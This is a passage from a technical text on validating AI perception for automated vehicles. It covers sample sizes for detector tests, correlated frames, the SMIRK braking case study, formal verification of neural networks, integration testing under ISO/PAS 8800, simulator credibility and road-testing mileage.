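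The normal approximation, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, works badly when failures are rare. If the detector misses no signs, even in a test of only ten, the estimated standard error is zero and the approximation implies a miss rate of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such approximations for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, though it is often wider than necessary.

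### Many frames of the same sign

These formulas assume independent tests, but frames of the same sign are not independent. Suppose the testers record 30 frames of each of 1,500 signs to check that the detector is right in at least 95 percent of frames. They have 45,000 frames, but many are nearly identical.

The correlation *r* measures how similar the results are for two frames of the same sign. It is 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 if the detector always gets every frame of a sign right or every frame wrong. With *m* frames per sign, correlation makes the variance of the overall score 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be with independent frames. Dividing the number of frames by this factor gives the effective sample size. If *r* is 0.5, that is

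45,000/(1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 2,900

Treating correlated frames as independent can change the outcome of a test. Suppose the detector must be right in at least 95 percent of frames, and it is right in 95.5 percent of the test frames. If the testers treat all 45,000 frames as independent, the one-sided 95 percent lower limit is 95.3 percent and the detector passes. With 2,900 effective frames, the limit is 94.9 percent and it fails.

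Testers can estimate *r* from their results, because *r* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between signs. In the earlier fog example, the detector was right in 59 percent of frames for the 10 percent of signs in fog and in 99 percent of frames for the rest. This gives an *r* of 0.30, so 45,000 frames would provide about as much information as 4,600 independent frames.

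Recording more frames of the same signs barely helps. If *r* is 0.5, 1,500 signs provide an effective sample of at most 3,000 independent frames, however many frames are recorded of each sign. For a requirement on the share of signs missed, the sample is the 1,500 signs, provided they are independent of one another. If the testers filmed them all on one rainy afternoon, the signs are not independent and the effective sample is smaller. *KinyaMed* describes a similar problem with text. Its test items came from a small number of seed phrases, so the effective sample was closer to the number of phrases than to the number of items.

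Researchers differ in how they handle the correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little of it remains after the car has driven ten metres. That may be reasonable for traffic, which changes quickly, but a faded sign stays faded throughout the approach. *The missing link* (2021), a safety case for a perception system, assumes that failures in successive frames are independent and calculates the chance of at least 14 failures in 55 frames. If the system failed in 10 percent of frames, that chance would be about 0.08 percent with independent failures, but 10 percent with fully correlated ones.

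### Results at night and in rain

The stop-sign requirement applies the same threshold in every listed condition because a good average can hide poor performance in one of them, as detector C's average did for wheelchair users.

Testers therefore divide the results into slices, such as night or heavy rain, and apply the criterion to each. Every slice needs enough signs to show whether the detector meets the criterion there. If 150 of the test signs are at night and the detector misses none of them, the testers can rule out only miss rates above 2 percent, ten times the permitted 0.2 percent.

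Testing all 1,728 combinations with 1,497 signs each would take about 2.6 million signs. Testing each condition separately would take only 5,988 evenly spread signs, because each sign counts toward one level of rain, one level of fog and so on. That would give each of the 21 levels at least 1,497 signs. However, it would not reveal a weakness that appears only when fog and darkness occur together.

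If the detector must pass in every slice, adding slices does not make it easier for a bad detector to pass. A detector that is too weak at night still has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the night test. But each added slice gives a good detector another chance to fail. If a detector had an 80 percent chance of passing each of 21 independent tests, it would pass all of them less than 1 percent of the time. The real figure would be higher because the slices share signs, but the team still needs more data than for one overall test.

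The testers should choose the slices before the test. If they search the results for the worst slice afterwards, a small slice may look bad by chance, and they would need new images to check whether the weakness is real.

### Using the same test set again

A team whose detector fails will want to retrain and retest it. *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) gives the usual rule of thumb that a test set should be used only once. Suppose a team follows this rule and tests 20 detectors, each with a miss rate of exactly 0.2 percent, on 1,497 fresh signs each. Each detector has a 5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

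Reusing the same signs adds another problem, because they turn into validation data once the developers learn from the results.

A team that expects up to 20 attempts can divide the permitted 5 percent risk by 20, a method called the Bonferroni correction. A test that allows no failures then needs 2,993 signs instead of 1,497. The team can reuse those signs if the developers learn only whether each detector passed and stop as soon as one does.

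Developers who keep updating a model after it passes need stronger protection. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), some of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, study this problem for medical software in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. In their procedure too, developers learn only whether each version passed. But each result can influence the next version, so 20 rounds allow 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million, possible tests. Dividing the 5 percent among all of them would lengthen the stop-sign test to about 8,400 signs without a miss.

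Feng and colleagues reduce this drawback in two ways. When a version passes, they transfer its share of the permitted risk to later tests, and they account for how similar successive versions are. In their experiments, this method controlled the rate of wrong approvals and approved more good versions than earlier methods did. Other methods, including the algorithm in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), let developers see more than a pass or fail. But Feng and colleagues warn that existing methods need immense datasets before their guarantees apply.

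### SMIRK, from requirements to results

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows one system from its requirements to its test results, and the code, data and safety case are published. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network called YOLOv5 checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects objects that look unlike the training data, to prevent unnecessary braking. The cage uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, usually badly when the object is unfamiliar.

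The ODD is deliberately small. It covers a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team adapted most of its requirements from earlier work. The 93 percent detection threshold, for instance, comes from an example in AMLAS, though the team checked it in a feasibility study and in system tests. A formal review led to two more requirements, which cover pedestrians of different sizes and appearances.

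The images show eight simulated people, each in 616 scenarios. The developers trained the detector on three of them and used two more for internal tests. They reserved the other three for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had taken no part in developing the model led the verification. It used 208,884 images, of which about 3 percent showed no pedestrian. The main results were:

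| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 metres | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made too many false detections. About half were pyramids, which the testers had included as objects that should not trigger the brake. The rest were children, for whom braking would have been right, but whose predicted bounding boxes overlapped too little with the true ones. The safety cage rejected all the pyramids, and Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the cage meets every requirement.

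SMIRK does not meet the written requirement that no more than 1 percent of five-frame sequences contain two or more misses. Its rate is 2.3 percent, which is within the 3 percent limit that the reported results apply instead.

SMIRK also performed worse on one type of pedestrian than the averages suggest. The safety cage rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. If he appeared in a third of the images at that distance, SMIRK missed him in more than 8 percent of them, above the 7 percent limit. This may be because the autoencoder was trained only on people in casual and business clothes. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, so a single mistake can make it miss a person for the rest of the approach.

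The effective sample is also much smaller than 208,884 images. The pedestrian images come from 1,848 scenarios, with about 110 images each. If *r* is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 3,700 independent images. For differences in appearance, the sample is only three people. Even if these three were a random sample and SMIRK had recognised all of them perfectly, the formula for tests without failures would rule out only that it fails on more than 63 percent of people.

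Borg and colleagues then tested the complete system. They reduced 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, direction and other factors to 25 scenarios with pedestrians, which they say cover every pair of values. But six pedestrian appearances and five walking directions already make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot cover them all.

The pedestrian came straight towards the car in only one scenario. She started 20 metres away, and the car, which started at 16 metres per second, hit her at 15.99. Immediate braking at 8 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to less than 4 metres per second. The paper records no delay between the radar's alert and the braking, so the alert may have come late. In another scenario, the car slowed from 11 metres per second but still hit the pedestrian at 3.11. Both scenarios counted as passes because the criterion required only that SMIRK start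 to brake.

Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and it predates ISO/PAS 8800. More recent case studies apply that document. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses it with ISO 26262 for a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery, a simpler case because the system has no complex sensors. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* applies ISO/PAS 8800 to an automated-driving feature. Hawkins's stop-sign example is the closest to SMIRK, but its only verification result is a graph of mAP against haze, so readers cannot check it for weak slices the way they can check SMIRK's published counts.

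## Robustness tests and formal proofs about neural networks

A detector that finds all 1,497 stop signs in a test may still miss almost 1 in 500 on the road, because the test covered only a sample. Engineers can sometimes prove a statement about every input in a defined set, which rules out any failure within that set, including failures no tester would have thought to look for. The proof gives no information about inputs outside the set, whereas a test on a random sample of signs is also evidence about signs that nobody photographed. A proof's value for safety therefore depends on which inputs the set contains.

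### Local robustness

Most proofs about image classifiers concern local robustness. Suppose a classifier gives an image *x* a score *f*ₖ(*x*) for each class *k* and outputs the class with the highest score. Let *x*₀ be an image whose correct class is *c*. The classifier is locally robust at *x*₀ with radius *ε* if

*f*꜀(*x*) > *f*ₖ(*x*) for every other class *k* and every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ *ε*

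where ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ is the largest difference between the two images in any single pixel value. In words, the classifier stays right if every pixel value changes by at most *ε*, whatever the pattern of the changes.

Even a tiny radius allows a huge number of images. A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255, there are 3²⁷⁰⁰ possible images, a number with almost 1,300 digits.

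In a robustness test, testers try some of the allowed changes to an image. They can add random noise or run an adversarial attack, which uses the network's gradients to search for a change that produces a wrong answer. If the attack succeeds, the changed image is a counterexample, which shows that the network is not robust at the original image. If it fails, a better attack might still succeed, and only a proof can rule that out.

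### Bounds, splits and solvers

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two of them is small enough to check by hand:

*y* = 1 − ReLU(2*x* − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2*x*)

Suppose *x* can be anything between 0.4 and 0.6, and the requirement is that *y* is at least 0.7. Testing *x* = 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 gives *y* = 0.9, 1 and 0.9, but leaves every other value of *x* unchecked.

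Bound propagation carries the whole input range through the network, one layer at a time. Both 2*x* − 1 and 1 − 2*x* lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 0.2. This gives a lower bound on *y* of 1 − 0.2 − 0.2, or 0.6. The bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it subtracts 0.2 twice even though the two ReLUs are never both positive for the same *x*. It does not show that the network fails either, because no input in the range gives 0.6.

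Splitting the range at *x* = 0.5 removes the problem. Between 0.4 and 0.5, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 0.2, so *y* is at least 0.8. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the second outputs 0 and the first at most 0.2, which gives the same bound. *y* is therefore at least 0.8 over the whole range, which meets the requirement.

Bounding each ReLU with a straight line instead of a constant avoids the split here. For an input *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(*z*) is at most 0.5*z* + 0.1. With *z* = 2*x* − 1, the two ReLUs together output at most (0.5*z* + 0.1) + (−0.5*z* + 0.1), which is 0.2 because the terms in *z* cancel. The linear bounds preserve the fact that both ReLUs depend on *z*, which separate intervals lose. In larger networks, linear bounds are still loose, and splitting is often necessary as well.

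An exact method can instead use a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints. Here the solver would search for a counterexample, an *x* between 0.4 and 0.6 that makes *y* less than 0.7. It treats each ReLU as two cases, on and off. If the first is on, *y* = 2 − 2*x*, which is below 0.7 only if *x* is above 0.65. If the second is on, *y* = 2*x*, which is below 0.7 only if *x* is below 0.35. No *x* between 0.4 and 0.6 meets either condition, so the requirement holds. If the requirement were that *y* be at least 0.85, the solver would return a counterexample such as *x* = 0.4.

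An exact method always reaches an answer eventually, but it can take a very long time. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off states. Tools avoid checking most of them by using bounds to show that a ReLU stays on, or stays off, for the whole input set. They then split only the remaining ReLUs into cases, or split the input ranges if the network has few inputs.

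### From ACAS Xu to image networks

Researchers have compared these methods longest on the networks of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs score the possible turn advisories. Researchers now check four properties on all 45 networks and six others on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

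In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool that combined an adversarial attack with linear bounds, but never split cases, found only 54 of the 139 proofs.

Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, compared with the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported a year earlier. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting and runs mainly on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94 percent, by proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between types of network:

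| Networks | Size | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Ten properties of the turn advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | Small pixel changes do not alter the class | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million parameters | The same, for changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
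| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | The same, for changes of 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | 52 × 52-pixel images | At least one box still reports the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Small pixel changes do not alter the sign | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. More problems went unsolved for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters than for a classifier with 138 million, because transformer calculations are harder to bound and the transformer problem set excluded images that a simple method could already verify.

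The two rows closest to the stop-sign detector are not encouraging. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, which are unusual in having binary weights. The detector in the other row has the same name as the one in Hawkins's example, but its designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one. Its images are only 52 pixels wide. A stop sign that spans 16 pixels of a 1,920-pixel-wide image would span less than half a pixel at that size. The property also requires only that one correct box survive, so it permits false detections.

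The 94 percent applies to problems that participants proposed, so it is not the chance that a tool could answer an engineer's own question. The proposers choose the networks, the size of the changes and the time limits, and participants vote on which problems count towards the main ranking. Almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark of very small networks that classify sentences. The winner solved all the problems in that benchmark and 91 percent of the rest.

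Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this tends to reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort photographs into ten classes. One classified 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to changes of 2/255 for 66.0 percent. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, classified 57.2 percent correctly, and robustness could be proved for 35.5 percent. For comparison, the stop-sign detector must be right in 95 percent of the frames that show a sign.

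Verification tools can give wrong results. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Vibecheck came second with none, although its developers had created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Errors are easiest to detect when somebody knows the right answer, so some benchmarks contain hidden counterexamples, but the transformer benchmark doesn't. ACT reported proofs for all of the benchmark's 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed the images with known counterexamples, which might have exposed a mistake. The organisers would like every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

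A correct proof may also fail to describe the network in the car exactly. Many tools model the network with exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, which can move a score very close to the threshold to the other side. Engineers can allow for this by proving the property with a margin or by using a tool that accounts for rounding.

### What a robustness proof leaves out

Even if the tools could prove local robustness for every image in the stop-sign test set, the proofs would show only that small pixel changes could not alter the detector's output on those images. The safety requirement covers every stop sign the car will meet, at different distances, in rain and fog, behind branches and under graffiti. The proofs would usually not cover even a photograph of the same sign taken a second later, because moving the camera changes many pixels by far more than 1/255.

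Critics of formal proofs object that the proved property is seldom the safety requirement. To prove that a network recognizes every stop sign, for example, engineers would need a mathematical description of all images that contain one, and nobody can write that description. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, avoided this difficulty because its inputs are physical quantities such as speed and position. A range of these values describes real situations, and an engineer can state what advice would be wrong in them.

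Local robustness still has some value for safety. An image classifier that gives a different answer after an invisible change to the image is behaving in a way nobody intended, and ISO/PAS 8800 calls for evidence against unintended behaviour. But a proof of local robustness supports the claim that the classifier is stable near known images, not that it achieves the required detection rate. Researchers have responded to the objection mainly by choosing input sets closer to real road conditions.

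### DeepCert and the haze limit

One approach replaces arbitrary pixel noise with a change that has a physical meaning. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, apply haze, contrast changes and blur to images at levels from 0 to 1. Their haze formula turns each pixel *x* into

*x*′ = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*

where *C* is the colour of the haze. At *ε* = 0 the image is unchanged, and at *ε* = 1 it is a single solid colour. Here *ε* measures the density of the haze, not the permitted change in each pixel. At 0.5, white haze moves a black pixel halfway to white, a change of about 127 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

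In a proof, the haze level is a variable that can take any value from 0 to a chosen limit. The solver Marabou takes the haze formula and the network as constraints and searches for a haze level at which some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If none exists, the classifier is right at every level up to the limit.

Robustness to pixel noise was a poor predictor of robustness to haze. For one image of a speed-limit sign, two small classifiers had the same smallest harmful pixel change, 0.002, but one failed at a haze level of 0.451 and the other at 0.225. For another image, the classifier that tolerated less noise tolerated more haze.

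Paterson and colleagues also tested for haze failures by repeatedly halving the range of levels in which the first failure seemed to lie. Testing and proof gave the same limit on all 30 sign images they compared. On a truck image from a second dataset, testing gave a limit of 0.365, but the solver found a failure at 0.0723, where the classifier labelled the truck as a car. The classifier was right again at 0.2. The halving search missed this failure because it tested no lower levels once the image passed at 0.25.

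The proofs covered only small classifiers, which classified about 82 and 85 percent of the speed-limit signs correctly. The team tested the convolutional networks, which were over 98 percent accurate, but proved nothing about them. Haze robustness can also be the wrong requirement. The convolutional networks classify a solid-colour image as one particular speed limit, so their accuracy on that sign barely falls even when haze hides it completely, whereas a safe system would report that it could not read the sign.

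Hawkins uses DeepCert to check the stop-sign detector. The chosen model keeps the required mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins does not state whether this result came from testing or proof, but testing is much more likely, because mAP is an average over many images and the proofs in DeepCert each cover a single image and a small classifier.

The requirement covers fog from none to "high", so the result satisfies it only if "high" means a haze level of 0.5 or less. By the fog formula used earlier for synthetic images, the haze level at distance *d* in fog of density *β* is roughly 1 − e^(−*βd*). With *β* at 0.015 per metre, a sign 80 metres away has a haze level of 0.70, well beyond the model's limit. The level falls to 0.5 only when the car is 46 metres from the sign, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 67 metres to stop gently.

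A sign at 80 metres stays within the limit only if *β* is at most about 0.0087 per metre. Visibility, commonly measured as the distance at which an object keeps 5 percent of its contrast, would then be roughly 350 metres. Fog can easily be several times thicker. Unless the ODD excludes such fog or the car slows down in it, a haze level of 0.5 does not meet a requirement that includes heavy fog. Hawkins wants the model to match a competent driver in fog, which the haze curve alone cannot show.

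### Generated scenes and small controllers

Most changes in a road scene are harder to write as a formula than haze, so some researchers put an image generator, itself a neural network, in front of the network they want to check. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark in which the generator draws a vehicle ahead of the car from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. The network being checked then estimates the distance from the image. The verification tools treat the two networks as one and try to prove that, for a given range of inputs, the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The winning tool solved 20 of 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12.

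Such a proof covers every image the generator can produce from those inputs, rather than small variations on one photograph. The proof is also easier for the tools, because they can split five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the images measure at most 64 by 64 pixels, and four numbers must represent everything in the scene except the distance. If the generator never produces an image of a vehicle in fog, the proof does not cover fog. Engineers would have to show that the generator represents the ODD well enough, which is again part of validating the specification.

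The size of a meaningful change matters too. In a benchmark on indoor robots, where the change is a movement or rotation of the camera, the best tools solved 99 of 100 problems, but the movements are as small as 0.01 millimetres. By comparison, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 67 centimetres between frames at 30 frames per second.

Proofs come closest to a safety requirement for small networks whose inputs are physical quantities, as with ACAS Xu. One benchmark tests whether a neural controller for a simplified quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, always reduces a measure of the drone's distance from its target state, so that the drone settles there. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, 68 of them with proofs. Another benchmark checks safety certificates, which are networks that mark which states of a machine are safe. A tool has to prove that every marked state satisfies the safety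 limits and that the machine can never move from a marked state to an unmarked one. The winning tool solved all 12 problems, six with proofs and six with counterexamples.

These proofs cover a whole range of states rather than the neighbourhood of a few examples, and a certificate of this kind could monitor a larger system that nobody can verify. However, the proofs depend on a model of how the machine moves, and the drone's model is a neural network trained to approximate the real motion. The proofs also assume that the controller or monitor receives the true state, which a car has to estimate through perception. Engineers might prove that a steering controller keeps the car in its lane as long as the estimated position is within 0.66 metres of the true one, but they would still need road data to measure how often the camera and lane detector are that accurate.

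## Confirming the allocated requirements in the assembled vehicle

A proof about a steering controller and a test of a sign detector both leave out the rest of the car. In use, the detector receives images from a camera on a moving vehicle, shares a computer with other software, and passes its results to components that other teams built. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers therefore assemble the AI system in steps and then check it again inside the encompassing system, which the document calls AI system safety validation. According to Hawkins, this validation must confirm that the integrated AI system fulfils its allocated safety requirements. His worked example ends earlier, with tests of the detector alone, but his stop-sign requirements show what the validation would involve.

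### What AI system safety validation takes as given

Despite its name, AI system safety validation is more like verification than requirements validation, because engineers measure a finished implementation against requirements they accept as correct. For the stop-sign system, they would check in the moving car that the system meets the limits for missed signs, false detections and position. If the required detection distance of 80 metres is too short for braking on snow, the AI system can pass these checks and the car can still slide through the junction.

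The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle have to find that kind of mistake through the hazard analysis and vehicle-level validation they carry out under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They also have to find faults outside the AI system. In Hawkins's design, the database that tracks objects around the car has limited capacity, so it sometimes has to merge or discard objects. On a crowded street, it might discard a stop sign that the detector had found correctly. The car would then fail to stop even though the AI system had fulfilled all three allocated requirements.

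For automated driving, ISO also refers engineers to ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification that was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024. ISO published it in 2025. It covers the design, verification and validation of the whole driving system, and one annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems.

Government rules can also set vehicle-level requirements. For example, UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety documentation and has the car tested. The regulation sets no mAP or recall for a trained model, so a manufacturer still has to derive those figures and show that they are sufficient.

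### Four combinations of results

Once the AI system has been tested in the vehicle, engineers know whether the model met its refined requirement (for the stop-sign detector, an mAP of at least 0.90 across the listed conditions) and whether the AI system fulfils its allocated requirements. Together, these results can also provide evidence about the refined requirement.

| | AI system fulfils the allocated requirements | AI system does not fulfil them |
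|---|---|---|
| Model meets the refined requirement | Limited support for the refined requirement | Evidence that the refined requirement is too weak, unless the fault lies elsewhere |
| Model does not meet the refined requirement | The refined requirement may be too strict | Little evidence about the refined requirement either way |

Detector A from the earlier review meets the refined requirement, but in the car it would fall short of the required 95 percent of frames. An mAP of 0.90 therefore does not guarantee that a model is good enough.

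Before rewriting the requirement, the engineers should rule out other causes, such as a camera that is out of focus or a test set that was too easy. They can do this by saving the images from the test drive, labelling them, and running the same model on them on the developers' computer:

- If the detection rate rises above 95 percent, the fault lies in the integration.
- If the detection rate stays low and the mAP has fallen below 0.90, the original test data did not represent what the car's camera sees.
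- If the detection rate stays low but the mAP is still at least 0.90, the refined requirement is too weak.

Detector B fails the refined requirement but would fulfil the allocated ones if it placed signs accurately enough. That would suggest that the threshold is too strict or that mAP is the wrong measure. But an undemanding test drive could produce the same result, since a detector that fails in fog may do well in clear weather. Engineers should therefore relax the requirement only if the drive covered the conditions in which the model failed.

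If the model and the AI system both fail, the refined requirement could be too weak, too strict or exactly right, because a very poor detector would produce this outcome in all three cases. The team has to improve the model before the vehicle can provide any evidence about the requirement.

It is easy to read too much into success at both levels. The refined requirement is supposed to be sufficient for any model that meets it, but the car contains only one of these models. If that model has an mAP of 0.97, its success in the vehicle is almost no evidence that a model that only just reaches 0.90 would also succeed, and the next version might score that low.

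Some invented probabilities show how little a success can add. Suppose the engineers are 70 percent sure that the refined requirement is adequate. If it is adequate, a model that meets it has a 98 percent chance of success in the vehicle, with the other 2 percent for faults in the test or the integration. If the requirement is inadequate, the model still has an 80 percent chance, because developers usually do better than the minimum. By Bayes' theorem, a success raises the engineers' confidence to

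0.7 × 0.98/(0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.74

A failure would lower it to 19 percent. The failure is more informative because it would be rare if the requirement were adequate.

Engineers can learn more from the vehicle test by deliberately degrading the detector. They could add software that deletes correct detections until the mAP drops to 0.90, and then repeat the test. This is similar to simulating a barely compliant component before a model exists, except that the rest of the car is real. Lowering the mAP from 0.97 to 0.90 would require deleting about 7 percent of the detections, so the detector would find at most 93 percent of signs. The AI system would then fail the 95 percent requirement, and the team would discover the flaw in the allocated requirement even though its real detector is excellent.

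### Integration tests

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a plan for combining the AI components step by step into the complete AI system. Hawkins explains that engineers must show that the combined parts match the architectural design and satisfy the AI safety requirements. Some faults appear only when two components work together.

Suppose the stop-sign system's pre-processing rejects 3 percent of the frames within 80 metres of a sign as too dark or noisy, and the detector finds the sign in 96 percent of the rest. The AI system then detects the sign in 0.97 × 0.96, or about 93 percent, of the frames. It fails the 95 percent requirement, although the detector would pass if tested alone. The engineers need to decide before the test whether a rejected frame counts as a miss, because a rejection could put the vehicle into a safe state.

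The position requirement depends even more on the installation. If the camera points one degree to the side of the direction used by the software, a sign 80 metres away appears 80 × tan 1°, or 1.4 metres, from its true position. This exceeds the 1.2-metre limit even if every bounding box is perfect. Processing delay also causes position error. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 1.2 metres in 0.06 seconds, less than two frames of video, so a system that does not correct for the delay could use up the whole permitted error.

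The team must also identify how the development computers differ from the one in the car, and evaluate whether the differences affect the safety requirements. Developers often convert a model to less precise arithmetic to make it run faster in the vehicle, which can change some of its outputs. A simple check is to run the same images on both computers and compare the boxes.

Other parts of the car can compensate for a weak detector. For example, the car might use a map or GPS position to stop at a sign that the camera misses. Stopping at all 500 signs on a route therefore does not show that the AI system detects signs in 95 percent of frames. Engineers have to record the AI system's output as well as the car's behavior.

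### Replaying recorded drives

In a replay test, engineers feed recorded sensor data into the assembled system as if the car were driving. They can replay the same drive on two versions of the software, so any difference in the results comes from the software, not from traffic or weather. Running the test on the vehicle's computer at normal speed also reveals delays and dropped frames.

Replay suits requirements on what the AI system reports, such as the three for stop signs. It is much less suited to requirements on how the car moves, because the recording does not respond to the car. Suppose the recorded car approached a sign at a steady 20 metres per second, but the new software brakes at 3 metres per second squared. After two seconds, a car under the new software would have travelled 34 metres, but the recording shows the view after 40. The sign therefore appears 6 metres closer than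 it should, and the difference grows with every frame.

Recordings also have to come from the right vehicle, because a drive recorded with a different camera, or with the same camera mounted higher, does not test the installation.

### Simulation and how to judge its credibility

A simulator can respond to the car, and engineers can use it to create situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage with people. But passing a simulated test is evidence about a real car only if the simulator is close enough to reality for the requirement being tested. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on virtual and physical testing, whose approach ISO adapted from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI in safety functions across industries.

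Engineers establish a simulator's credibility for a particular use. A simulator needs the right tyre grip, brake response and delays to predict where a car will stop, but predicting whether a detector will see a sign requires images that affect the detector as real ones do. A general statement that a simulator "matches reality" is of little use because the same simulator can predict braking accurately and give misleading results for detection.

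Engineers usually drive some scenarios on a test track, reproduce them in the simulator and compare the results. They should keep these runs separate from the ones they used to adjust the simulator, just as they would keep a model's test data separate from its training data.

Suppose they compare 40 approaches to a stop sign, and the system first detects the sign at an average of 84 metres on the track but 91 metres in the simulator. The simulator is too optimistic by 7 metres on average, and the difference varies between approaches with a standard deviation of 6 metres. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a new simulated approach predicts detection by 80 metres in the real car, with about 95 percent probability, only if the simulated detection comes at

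80 + 7 + 1.645 × 6 ≈ 97 metres

or earlier. A team that accepted any simulated detection beyond 80 metres would approve many approaches that fail on the road.

Averages can also agree when the simulator is wrong about individual cases. Suppose the car fails 4 of the 40 approaches on the track and a different 4 in the simulator. Both failure rates are 10 percent, but the simulator has predicted none of the real failures. Engineers who want to use it to find dangerous scenarios therefore need to compare each track run with the simulated run of the same approach.

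The comparison applies only to conditions like those on the track. If all 40 approaches took place on dry days, the 7-metre difference might be much larger in rain, where the simulator also has to imitate drops on the lens and reflections from the road. Some published results, such as those for the SMIRK braking system, include no such comparison.

### Track tests

On a test track, engineers use the real car, computer and brakes, and they control most of the scene. They can survey the exact position of a sign, cover half of it with branches, wet the road, and repeat the approach at several speeds. The track is therefore the best place to check the 1.2-metre position requirement and to confirm that the simulator's predictions hold in difficult cases.

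A test track is a poor place to measure how often failures occur. To show that it misses at most 0.2 percent of signs, the car must detect at least 1,497 signs without a miss. At ten approaches an hour for eight hours a day, a team could complete that many approaches in 19 days, but with only 20 different signs it would mostly be repeating the same tests. Engineers also choose the scenes, so the track contains only the difficulties they thought to include.

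### Road driving and the RAND calculation

Road driving exposes the vehicle to signs and situations that nobody selected for the test. The distance needed to test the stop-sign requirement is manageable. At an illustrative rate of 500 signs per 1,000 miles, a car meets 1,497 signs in about 3,000 miles, provided the route keeps leading to new ones. Testing in rare conditions takes longer. If only 1 percent of the signs were in thick fog, the car would have to drive about 300,000 miles to meet 1,497 of them in those conditions. The team also needs an independent record of where the signs are, because the AI system's log does not contain the signs it missed.

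Showing that the whole vehicle is safe is far harder, because serious crashes are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety by test driving alone. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Their simplest case assumes nobody dies during the test. It uses the same formula as the stop-sign test without failures, with miles in place of signs and the death rate per mile in place of the miss rate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the vehicle's death rate is no higher than the human rate requires 275 million miles of driving. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

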